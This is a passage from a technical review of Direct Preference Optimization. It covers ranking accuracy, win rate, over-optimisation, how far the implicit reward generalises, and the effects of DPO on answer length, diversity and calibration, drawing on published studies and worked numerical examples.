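If 75% of people prefer the first response in the worked pair, perfect training shifts the log-probability gap towards that response by (log 3)/0.1, or about 11. The reference model favours the rejected response by 20, so even the exact solution to DPO's objective ranks the pair wrongly, with the rejected response still about 8,200 times likelier. The ranking would be correct only if more than 88% of people preferred the first response.

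Such cases were too rare to explain the low scores. The table compares four models with the ideal on validation data from AlpacaFarm. The ideal depends on β, so the researchers calculated it for a range of β values, and the table gives the medians. The last two columns use the average log-probability per token, which removes the direct effect of length.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
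|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap between actual and ideal accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The scores of 40–42% are below chance largely because people often prefer the longer response, and every additional token lowers a response's total probability. When responses are compared by their per-token probability instead, the models score slightly above chance.

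The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The formula needs the true share of people who prefer each response, but datasets contain at most a few ratings per pair. If all the raters agree, the recorded share is 100% and the ideal ratio is infinite, so the researchers substituted a slightly lower share. Their choice affects the result. With β = 0.1, a share of 99% adds 46 to the ideal log ratio, and a share of 99.9% adds 69. The formula also assumes that the model has been trained perfectly on the pairs being tested, but the test used validation pairs. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor generalisation rather than from the DPO objective, which Chen and colleagues hold responsible.

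Their second experiment avoids this problem because it measures rankings on the training data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly, and a few correct rankings became wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, which is expected because differences in log-probability add up over tokens.

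*SimPO* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in a different dataset. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs to which a DPO model gave a positive margin, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Preference accuracy on those pairs can therefore be near 100% while per-token ranking accuracy is little more than 50%.

### Does the ranking of other people's text matter?

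Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It can change without affecting what users see. In the worked pair, the two responses end with probabilities of about 10⁻⁵⁴ and 10⁻⁵⁰. The model will never write either of them, so reversing their order would make no visible difference. Users see the answers to which the model gives most of its probability, and these are usually missing from the dataset.

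In an artificial example with only three possible answers, A is the preferred response, B is the rejected one, and the third appears in no preference pair.

| | A | B | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.18, and the model now ranks A above B. Suppose A beats the comparison model's answer 80% of the time and B beats it 50% of the time. If the third answer wins 10% of its comparisons, the model's win rate falls from 59.5% to 33%. If the third answer wins 90%, the win rate rises from 67.5% to 85%. The margin, preference accuracy and ranking accuracy are the same in both cases.

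Real models can also generate well without classifying the dataset's pairs well. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares offline models, which trained on a fixed set of pairs, with online models, which kept generating new pairs for a preference model to label. Both used the IPO loss. A separate, larger model labelled the original data and judged the final answers, so a mismatch between labels and judge cannot explain the results. The offline models reached a preference accuracy of 60–70% on the original pairs. The online models stayed slightly below 50%, yet they generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

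Among the offline runs alone, preference accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The models were also tested on pairs of their own samples, which are the texts that matter for generation. No model, online or offline, classified these pairs significantly better than chance at any point in training. The policies were T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to current models, but they show that a model can improve its answers without becoming a better classifier of a fixed dataset.

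Ranking accuracy can be informative early in training, however. Chen and colleagues tracked it alongside the win rate during one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers to training prompts. Both rose at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so the usual test for overfitting would not have detected the drop in win rate.

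In a second test, the researchers varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its part of the margin by a constant between 0 and 2. Win rate and ranking accuracy moved together more closely when the constant was larger. A plausible explanation is that a model close to its reference still writes similar text, so a general improvement shows up in both measures, but once the model moves further from its reference, the old pairs no longer indicate what it writes. Both tests used a single dataset and small models.

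### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that if preferences are the only evidence about quality, a form of win rate is the only sound way to score a model. They require a score to meet two conditions. First, if there is only one prompt and each model has only one answer to it, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the trained model's answer to the comparison model's. Second, the score must weight each answer by how often the model writes it. For example, if a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison models.

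These conditions leave very little choice. Any model is a mixture of simple models that each write one fixed answer, so its score has to be an average over its answers:

score = average of h(P(y beats y′))

Here y is an answer from the trained model, y′ is one from the comparison model, and the average also runs over prompts. The function h can be any increasing function, and h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate. Preference accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second condition because they count a pair the same however likely the model is to generate its responses.

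The proof concerns true preferences, but in practice a language model usually judges the answers in place of people, and it has its own biases, such as a bias towards long answers. Results can also depend on the choice of comparison model and prompts. Because the win rate is an average, a model that always writes its single best answer scores at least as well as one that writes many different good answers, so the win rate can rise even while the model's answers lose much of their variety.

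The same paper explains why a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. With a fixed dataset, training can move probability to poor answers outside it, as in the three-answer example. Sampling the pairs from the initial model doesn't solve this, because the model's answers change during training. Even sampling fresh pairs at every step doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, because the DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict people's choices, and those predictions can improve without the model writing better answers.

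RLHF's objective corresponds directly to a form of win rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but this advantage did not appear in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. They trained Pythia 2.8B with RLHF and with DPO, and compared the results with the win rates that perfect optimisation would give. DPO came close to its expected win rate when the penalty for leaving the reference model was strong and fell short when it was weak. RLHF fell far short of its expected win rate. An objective that matches win rate is of limited use if training cannot optimise it, which helps explain why DPO remains competitive.

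### Over-optimisation

In RLHF, too much training against a reward model can lower the quality of the answers even as their score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy, and the paper tracked how the gold score changed as the proxy score was optimised. DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but that may not make it immune.

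In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the models' win rate first rose and then fell. The researchers saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

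The decline could begin very early. Under a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models were at their best after a quarter of the first epoch. They had seen each training pair at most once by then, so memorisation of the pairs does not easily explain the decline. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO, which is consistent with IPO's finite target for the margin.

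Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Following Gao and colleagues, the team fitted the win rates with a curve of the form

d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants. The curve rises from zero, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then declines. It halved the typical error of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline more than they support this particular formula.

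The study also tested whether the training log could be used to identify the best models. For DPO and SLiC, preference accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better. *SimPO* reports a related result for a loss that uses no reference model and requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount. As that amount increased, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

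### Is a falling implicit reward a warning sign?

The margin doesn't show whether the preferred response has become less likely, so that response's implicit reward might be more useful to track. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the fall in this reward on held-out pairs. As the reward fell, the win rate again rose at first and then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even required for improvement. Their evidence doesn't establish that the fall is required. The implicit reward falls as training continues, so the early improvement would coincide with the fall whether or not it depended on the fall.

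*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on a customer-service agent, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. The agent attempted the same tasks several times. Where a successful and a failed attempt diverged, Tang used the next action in the successful attempt as the preferred response and the next action in the failed one as the rejected response, which gave 161 pairs. The agent's results improved under configurations that kept the implicit reward of the preferred actions positive. Configurations in which that reward became negative led to catastrophic forgetting, even though their margins were higher.

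The two findings are compatible, because displacement does more harm where few responses are acceptable. A good summary can be worded in many ways, but an agent that has to look up a reservation before cancelling it has far fewer acceptable actions. But Tang's evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and one benchmark, and the best configuration raised the average reward only from 0.338 to 0.355. The sign of the preferred reward is a warning signal that is easy to check for tasks of this kind, but it is not an established rule.

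### How far the implicit reward generalises

Accuracy on held-out pairs is more informative than accuracy on training pairs, but both sets normally come from the same sources. To test accuracy on other sources, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others. For comparison, they trained a conventional reward model on the same data.

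On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the conventional reward model were about equally accurate. The conventional model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons there, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across all the tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. It also did worse when only the source of the responses changed and a Llama 3 model wrote new answers to familiar prompts. Something similar happens in DPO itself, where the trained model soon writes text unlike the responses in its dataset.

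A difference of a few points in accuracy can have a larger effect on generated text. Lin and colleagues generated new responses with a Gemma 2B model, ranked them with either a conventional reward model or the implicit reward, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. After the first round of DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the conventional reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

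*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the wording of the responses. In one experiment, models learned to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. The implicit reward was 100% accurate on these responses, for both old and new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses with different tokens, its accuracy fell to about 2%, while a conventional reward model's accuracy stayed at 100%.

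An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Training to prefer agreement gave reworded disagreement the higher implicit reward almost every time. The analysis of a single update explains how this can happen. The effect of an update on a new response's implicit reward depends on how the response's tokens compare with those of the training pair. The update tends to raise the reward where the new response has the same token as the preferred one, but it can lower the reward where the new response has a different token that could have stood in the same place, because the two tokens compete for probability. For example, raising the probability of "yes" may lower that of "certainly", and lowering the probability of "no" can raise that of "never". A conventional reward model instead computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response, which depends more on meaning than on wording.

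The reversal is probably not typical of ordinary data, because the implicit reward still ranked the rewordings correctly on average in Ren and Sutherland's runs. Their rewordings were long texts that probably kept many of the original tokens, while the agreement experiment used a few responses and replaced the wording. The 2025 study found a milder form of the same weakness with realistic data from UltraFeedback, where the implicit reward was generally less accurate than a conventional reward model on paraphrased or translated responses.

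For mathematics and code, by contrast, the implicit reward from the same UltraFeedback training did as well as the conventional one or better. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which the implicit reward did worse on nearly all unfamiliar data. The earlier tests mostly involved chat and summaries, and changed the wording along with the topic. In both studies, accuracy on one set of pairs was a poor guide to accuracy on text from another source.

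The 2025 study also provides the clearest example of a model that can recognise correct answers but cannot generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which only the preferred route was valid. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model generated no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

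The mathematics of the implicit reward allows this outcome. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, they can end with only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though preference accuracy is 100%.

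### Reading a training log

A rising margin on the training pairs shows that optimisation is working and that the model separates the labelled responses more strongly than its reference does. If the margin also rises on held-out pairs, what the model has learned also applies to new responses from the same sources. Neither result shows whether the answers the model generates have improved.

The average margin can also be positive when most pairs have negative margins. If one pair in ten has a margin of 5 and the other nine have margins of −0.1, the average is 0.41, but the preference accuracy is 10%. Margins from runs with different values of β are not directly comparable, because a margin of 1 means that the gap has grown by 10 with β = 0.1 and by 100 with β = 0.01. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) therefore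 tried at least six values of β per method and compared the resulting models by win rate, with KL divergence as an additional diagnostic.

Developers can record the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses separately, with no extra computation, to see whether either response has become less likely. The margin alone doesn't show this. They can also estimate the model's KL divergence from the reference model on a few hundred prompts to see how far it has moved overall. The comparison of online and offline training used 256 prompts with one answer each. If this estimate rises quickly, developers have reason to test earlier checkpoints, since the best one may come well before the end of the first epoch.

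Choosing between checkpoints requires generated text. Zhang and Ranganath recommend selecting them by something other than the loss, such as the win rate. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences are weak evidence. The final figure should come from prompts not used for selection. If a task's results can be checked, they are a better criterion than a judge's opinion. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes saving a DPO checkpoint every 50 steps and choosing by accuracy on a development set instead of by loss. Accuracy tests are also necessary because reasoning can deteriorate while the margin grows.

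Testing one answer per prompt doesn't measure what the model could write on other attempts. A model that has become more reliable on its first attempt may have lost rarer, better answers that later reinforcement learning could have reinforced. *Thomson* interprets rising accuracy and margins as evidence of effective preference learning, but also measures the reward the model reaches on held-out tasks with different numbers of attempts. Its DPO model did better than the model it was trained from at every number of attempts.

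## Effects on length, diversity and calibration

Language models usually write longer answers after DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models on pairs from UltraFeedback and compared the answers they gave to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Three of the models had received only SFT beforehand, and the other three were published chat models with more extensive post-training.

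| Model | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after | Length-controlled win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, SFT | 220 | 266 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, SFT | 167 | 235 | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 173 | 204 | 7.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 34.1% | 35.6% |

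The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if it were as long as the comparison model's. Answers grew by 8% to 41% on this benchmark. The effect on length also depends on the prompts. On MT-Bench, Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers shrank from 359 tokens to 321.

### Why the loss can favour longer answers

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in each response and applies the logistic function once, to the difference between the two sums. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a response's token length from its feedback length, the number of units that are compared separately. In DPO the feedback length is always one, so a long response can accumulate a large implicit reward from many small changes. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the summed log-ratio rises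 by 6 for a 300-token response and by 4 for a 200-token response. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.2 to the margin when the longer response is preferred, even though the change has nothing to do with quality. When the longer response is rejected, a general fall in log-probability widens the margin instead. The bias towards length therefore arises only if preferred responses are longer on average in the training data.

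The length of a model's answers depends on how likely it is to produce the token that ends a response. A long preferred response continues at hundreds of positions and stops at only one, so raising its probability makes stopping less likely at most of them. If the rejected response stops earlier, lowering its probability also makes stopping there less likely. Small changes in the probability of stopping can have a large effect on length because the model can stop at many points. A model that stops after each sentence with probability 1/5 writes five sentences on average, and one that stops with probability 1/10 writes ten. This fits measurements by Liu, Liu and Cohan, in which the end-of-response token lost more probability than any other common token.

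*Length Desensitization* derives the bias differently. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, and longer responses have lower probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore mainly raises the preferred response's probability when that response is longer. When the rejected response is longer, they argue, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which does little to promote the shorter, preferred one. Like Yan and colleagues' argument about slopes, this argument depends on the choice of units. Yuan and colleagues' analysis of overlapping gradients supports the conclusion better. A longer response tends to have a larger gradient, so a longer preferred response tends to pull both log-probabilities up, and a longer rejected one tends to push both down.

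The same paper's experiment is more convincing than its derivation. In each pair of responses, the researchers took the longer one's extra tokens, those beyond the length of the shorter one, and multiplied their log-probabilities by a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of 0.5, Llama-3 8B Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 308 tokens, fewer than before DPO, and its length-controlled win rate rose to 44.0%. The extra tokens therefore cause much of the growth in length. Applying the constant only to preferred responses, or only to rejected ones, reduced the average to about 350 tokens, which conflicts with the paper's claim that longer preferred responses are the primary cause. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results than a constant of 0.5, so they also carry some information about quality.

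### Separating length from quality

DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when preferred responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data, and a smaller β gave longer answers.

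DPO's ideal solution helps explain this amplification. Suppose 100 additional tokens add 0.5 to a response's reward, so that people choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 62% of the time. The ideal model multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). This raises the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.5 and 148 when β = 0.1. RLHF has the same ideal solution, so this part of the bias isn't specific to DPO.

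Park and colleagues counteract it by charging a price α for each token in RLHF's objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this price gives

loss = −log σ(margin + α(length of y⁺ − length of y⁻))

If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and α = 0.01, the extra term is 1. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, as if the model had already partly learned that preference. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

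The penalty greatly shortened the answers. At the same β, win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer text, similar win rates with much shorter answers suggest that much of the added length was unnecessary.

The paper's headline result, an improvement of up to 20% at equal length, comes from comparing models with different values of β. Models trained with a length penalty and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalised models had also moved further from the reference model. Part of the gain may therefore come from the smaller β, which the length penalty made usable.

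The length penalty also changed how training progressed. In the dialogue run with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. If so, length explains some of the early over-optimisation seen in other DPO runs.

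They also looked for length bias in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the DPO models' own answers. They conclude that the bias appears when the model leaves its training distribution. However, some of this correlation would arise even if the model had no bias towards length. When a model writes its own text, the expected log-ratio of each new token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to accumulate more implicit reward. This may be why the correlation also appeared in models trained with the length penalty.

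DPO and PPO can produce answers of different lengths even when they start from the same model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL student workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used each method to train a LLaMA-7B SFT model on a mixture of general and safety preferences. A judge model compared the conciseness of the models' answers with that of reference answers. On prompts like those in training, the SFT model did at least as well as the reference 61% of the time, the DPO model 43% and the PPO model 62%. On Reddit summaries, the DPO and SFT models scored about the same. Human raters agreed with the judge model's conciseness ratings in only 63% of cases.

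### How length-controlled judging changes the gains

Judges' preference for length can make a model look better than it is. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. They also note that the best open models matched closed ones on AlpacaEval's uncorrected score but lagged well behind after a correction for length.

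The correction can also increase DPO's gain. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, it more than doubled the gain on complete responses. In the six runs on UltraFeedback, the corrected gains ranged from 0.1 to 4.2 points, so DPO brought some improvement beyond the effect of length, except in the Llama-2 SFT model. Length-controlled scores adjust only for the judge's bias and don't measure the time a user loses reading an answer that is too long.

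### Searching for the most likely answer

Beam search can also make a fixed DPO model's answers longer. At each step, it extends several partial answers (beams) and keeps the most probable ones. *From r to Q* shows that, in the ideal DPO model, the most probable answer is also the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for departing from the reference model. Searching with more beams should therefore improve the answers if the implicit reward is accurate.

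The researchers tested this with Pythia 2.8B on 256 Reddit posts, using three values of β. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 10–15% higher than with one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, despite GPT-4's bias towards longer text. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of the implicit reward, occurring here without further training. The rule for scoring beams may also contribute. Each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, which favours short answers, but common software removes that advantage by dividing the total by length.

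### What diversity means

Diversity within a prompt is the variety among several answers to the same prompt. Diversity across prompts is the variety among answers to different prompts, and it is low if a model gives every answer the same structure or tone. A model can have one without the other. For example, it might tell the same story whenever it is asked for one about dragons, and a completely different story, also the same each time, whenever it is asked for one about trains.

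Token entropy measures uncertainty at a single position. It is the sum of −p log p over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the "The film was" example, one downward push on "dull" lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.63. High entropy doesn't guarantee varied content, because the probability may be spread over synonyms. An answer with low average entropy can still contain an important choice, such as an even chance of "yes" or "no" at the start.

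Researchers usually measure diversity within a prompt by sampling 10 to 16 answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Lexical measures count distinct words and phrases. Semantic measures convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between the vectors.

### Diversity before and after DPO

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, coding and story writing. The table gives the average semantic diversity after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

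| Version of Olmo 3 | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |

DPO removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity, but only about a tenth of the Think model's. On three mathematics and code tasks, it even made the Think model's answers slightly more diverse. The Think model had already lost most of its diversity in SFT, where its examples came from just two teacher models. The two models also used different preference pairs, and the Instruct model's SFT began from the Think model's SFT version, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause of the difference.

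Less variety is not always harmful, since some of the lost answers may be wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the decline in variety from the base model remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% for instructions with a verifiable format and 38% for one set of programming problems. For stories, the number of effectively different answers among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. All these results cover the whole of post-training, not DPO alone.

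*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how unlikely a language model rates each new answer, given the earlier ones. On both prompt sets, diversity fell from the base model to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and again after reinforcement learning. The three comparisons were preregistered, and all were statistically significant. The answers were matched for length, so longer answers alone do not explain the decline at the DPO stage.

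Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, where the model draws tokens with their unmodified probabilities:

| Prompts | Semantic diversity, SFT | Semantic diversity, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| Harder, multi-step instructions | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.362 |

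The declines range from 2% to 11%. The paper's combined diversity score hardly changed, from 0.469 to 0.474 on prompts like those in training, because lexical diversity rose as semantic diversity fell. Olmo 3's answers also became more varied in wording but more similar in content over the whole of post-training. Measuring only lexical diversity can therefore miss the loss of semantic diversity. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1 reduced the DPO model's semantic diversity from 0.246 to 0.069, a far larger change than DPO caused.

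All of these measurements concern diversity among responses to the same prompt. The evidence on diversity across prompts comes mainly from studies of RLHF. Kirk and colleagues, whose design the workshop paper extends, found that RLHF with PPO reduced both kinds of diversity.

### Three possible causes

The objective itself can favour concentrating probability on a few responses. In the earlier three-response example, the reference model's entropy is 1.03. The ideal model's entropy is 1.08 with β = 5, 1.00 with β = 1 and almost zero with β = 0.1. So a weak tilt towards an unlikely response (large β) can increase diversity, but a strong tilt (small β) almost eliminates it. The penalty also does not even out the probabilities of equally good responses, which keep the ratio they had under the reference model. This cause of lost diversity applies equally to RLHF, and more preference data would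 not remove it.

The squeezing effect comes from how training reaches a solution rather than from the solution itself. If it is an important cause of the loss of diversity, that loss should be larger when the model would rarely write the rejected responses.

The labels are another possible source. Annotators might prefer familiar text even when a more unusual answer is just as good. Suppose their reward is the answer's quality plus γ log π₀, where γ is the strength of this taste and π₀ stands in for how typical the text is. DPO's ideal solution then becomes proportional to

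π₀^(1 + γ/β) × exp(quality/β)

If γ equals β, the exponent is 2, and three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A preference for typical text would therefore reduce diversity even among answers of the same quality, whereas labels based on quality alone would leave their proportions unchanged.

The before-and-after studies can't separate these causes because they compare models from finished training stages that differ in several ways. A direct test would start from one SFT model and independently vary β, the source of the rejected responses, and how typical the preferred responses are.

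### A wider spread of internal representations

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide evidence of the opposite. It examined checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The number of directions the model's hidden states use rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

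The measure, effective rank, starts from the final hidden state for each of 15,000 web texts. The researchers find the main directions in which these vectors vary and calculate the share of the total variance, pᵢ, that lies along each one. Then

effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

If three directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 3. If the shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it is about 1.5. Li and colleagues compare DPO to contrastive learning, a method from computer vision that trains a network to separate matching from non-matching examples and also tends to spread out the network's representations. The DPO loss has the same form, with one non-matching example.

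Effective rank measures how varied a model's hidden states are across thousands of inputs, not how varied its answers are to a single input. A model could give every prompt a distinctive hidden state and still answer each prompt the same way every time. Answers can also become less varied while effective rank stays the same. For example, doubling every token's output vector doubles all the logits but leaves the hidden states and their effective rank unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The rise in effective rank during DPO is therefore compatible with less varied answers.

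Li and colleagues linked the later fall in rank to behaviour. On competition mathematics problems, the model after reinforcement learning solved more problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but less able to find some rarer solutions. The comparison is not evidence that the earlier rise in rank made the DPO model's answers more varied than the SFT model's, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational. In Olmo 3's Think version, reinforcement learning slightly increased the semantic diversity of the answers.

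### Do probabilities still match accuracy?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy across groups of answers with similar probabilities, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 70 are correct, and gives another 100 a probability of 0.6 and 60 are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

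*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO tends to cause overconfidence because it fits the probability that people prefer one response to another, while SFT fits the probability of the response itself. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and 70% of raters prefer the first. SFT on the raters' favourite answers would minimise its loss by giving the first answer a probability of 0.70. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when the first answer is about 4,800 times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 0.9998. The margin between the answers (the log of that ratio, 8.47) still predicts the raters' choices correctly, since σ(0.1 × 8.47) = 0.70, but the first answer's own probability would match the raters' 70% in this example only with β = 1.

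*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports overconfidence in a DPO-trained model, a Llama-3.1-8B from the Tülu family, which had a calibration error of 0.195 on questions with four options. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, reduced the error to 0.113, and further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. Temperature scaling removed only about 40% of the error, so the model's probabilities were probably not just too sharp by the same factor everywhere. These figures don't show how much of the overconfidence DPO caused, because they don't include the error of the SFT model that DPO started from.

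Janiak and colleagues observed that factual accuracy hardly changed when they raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1, and they suggest that alignment had made the models overconfident. The studies they cite for this side effect examined RLHF. In their own results, the share of answers at least as factual as the reference fell by 1.4 percentage points for the DPO model and 2.1 for the SFT model. This is weak evidence that DPO changed calibration, because the SFT model was almost as insensitive to temperature.

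## Effects on instruction following and capability

After DPO, a model's answers can score higher with a judge model yet follow exact instructions less reliably. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a judge model to rate general helpfulness. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, a required phrase or an output format, but it doesn't assess whether the answers are good. IFBench works the same way with a separate set of constraints.

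Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a lighthouse in at most 50 words, and the judge prefers a vivid 70-word answer to a plain 45-word one. Training on this pair with DPO makes the model more likely to exceed word limits. A model that learns to open with a friendly sentence, add headings or write more will also break some constraints on form, even if no prompt in the preference data contained one.

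Small drops in accuracy on each constraint also add up, because a prompt usually counts as passed only if the answer meets every constraint. If a model meets each of three constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes the prompt 86% of the time. At 92% per constraint, it passes 78% of the time.

### Scores before and after the DPO stage

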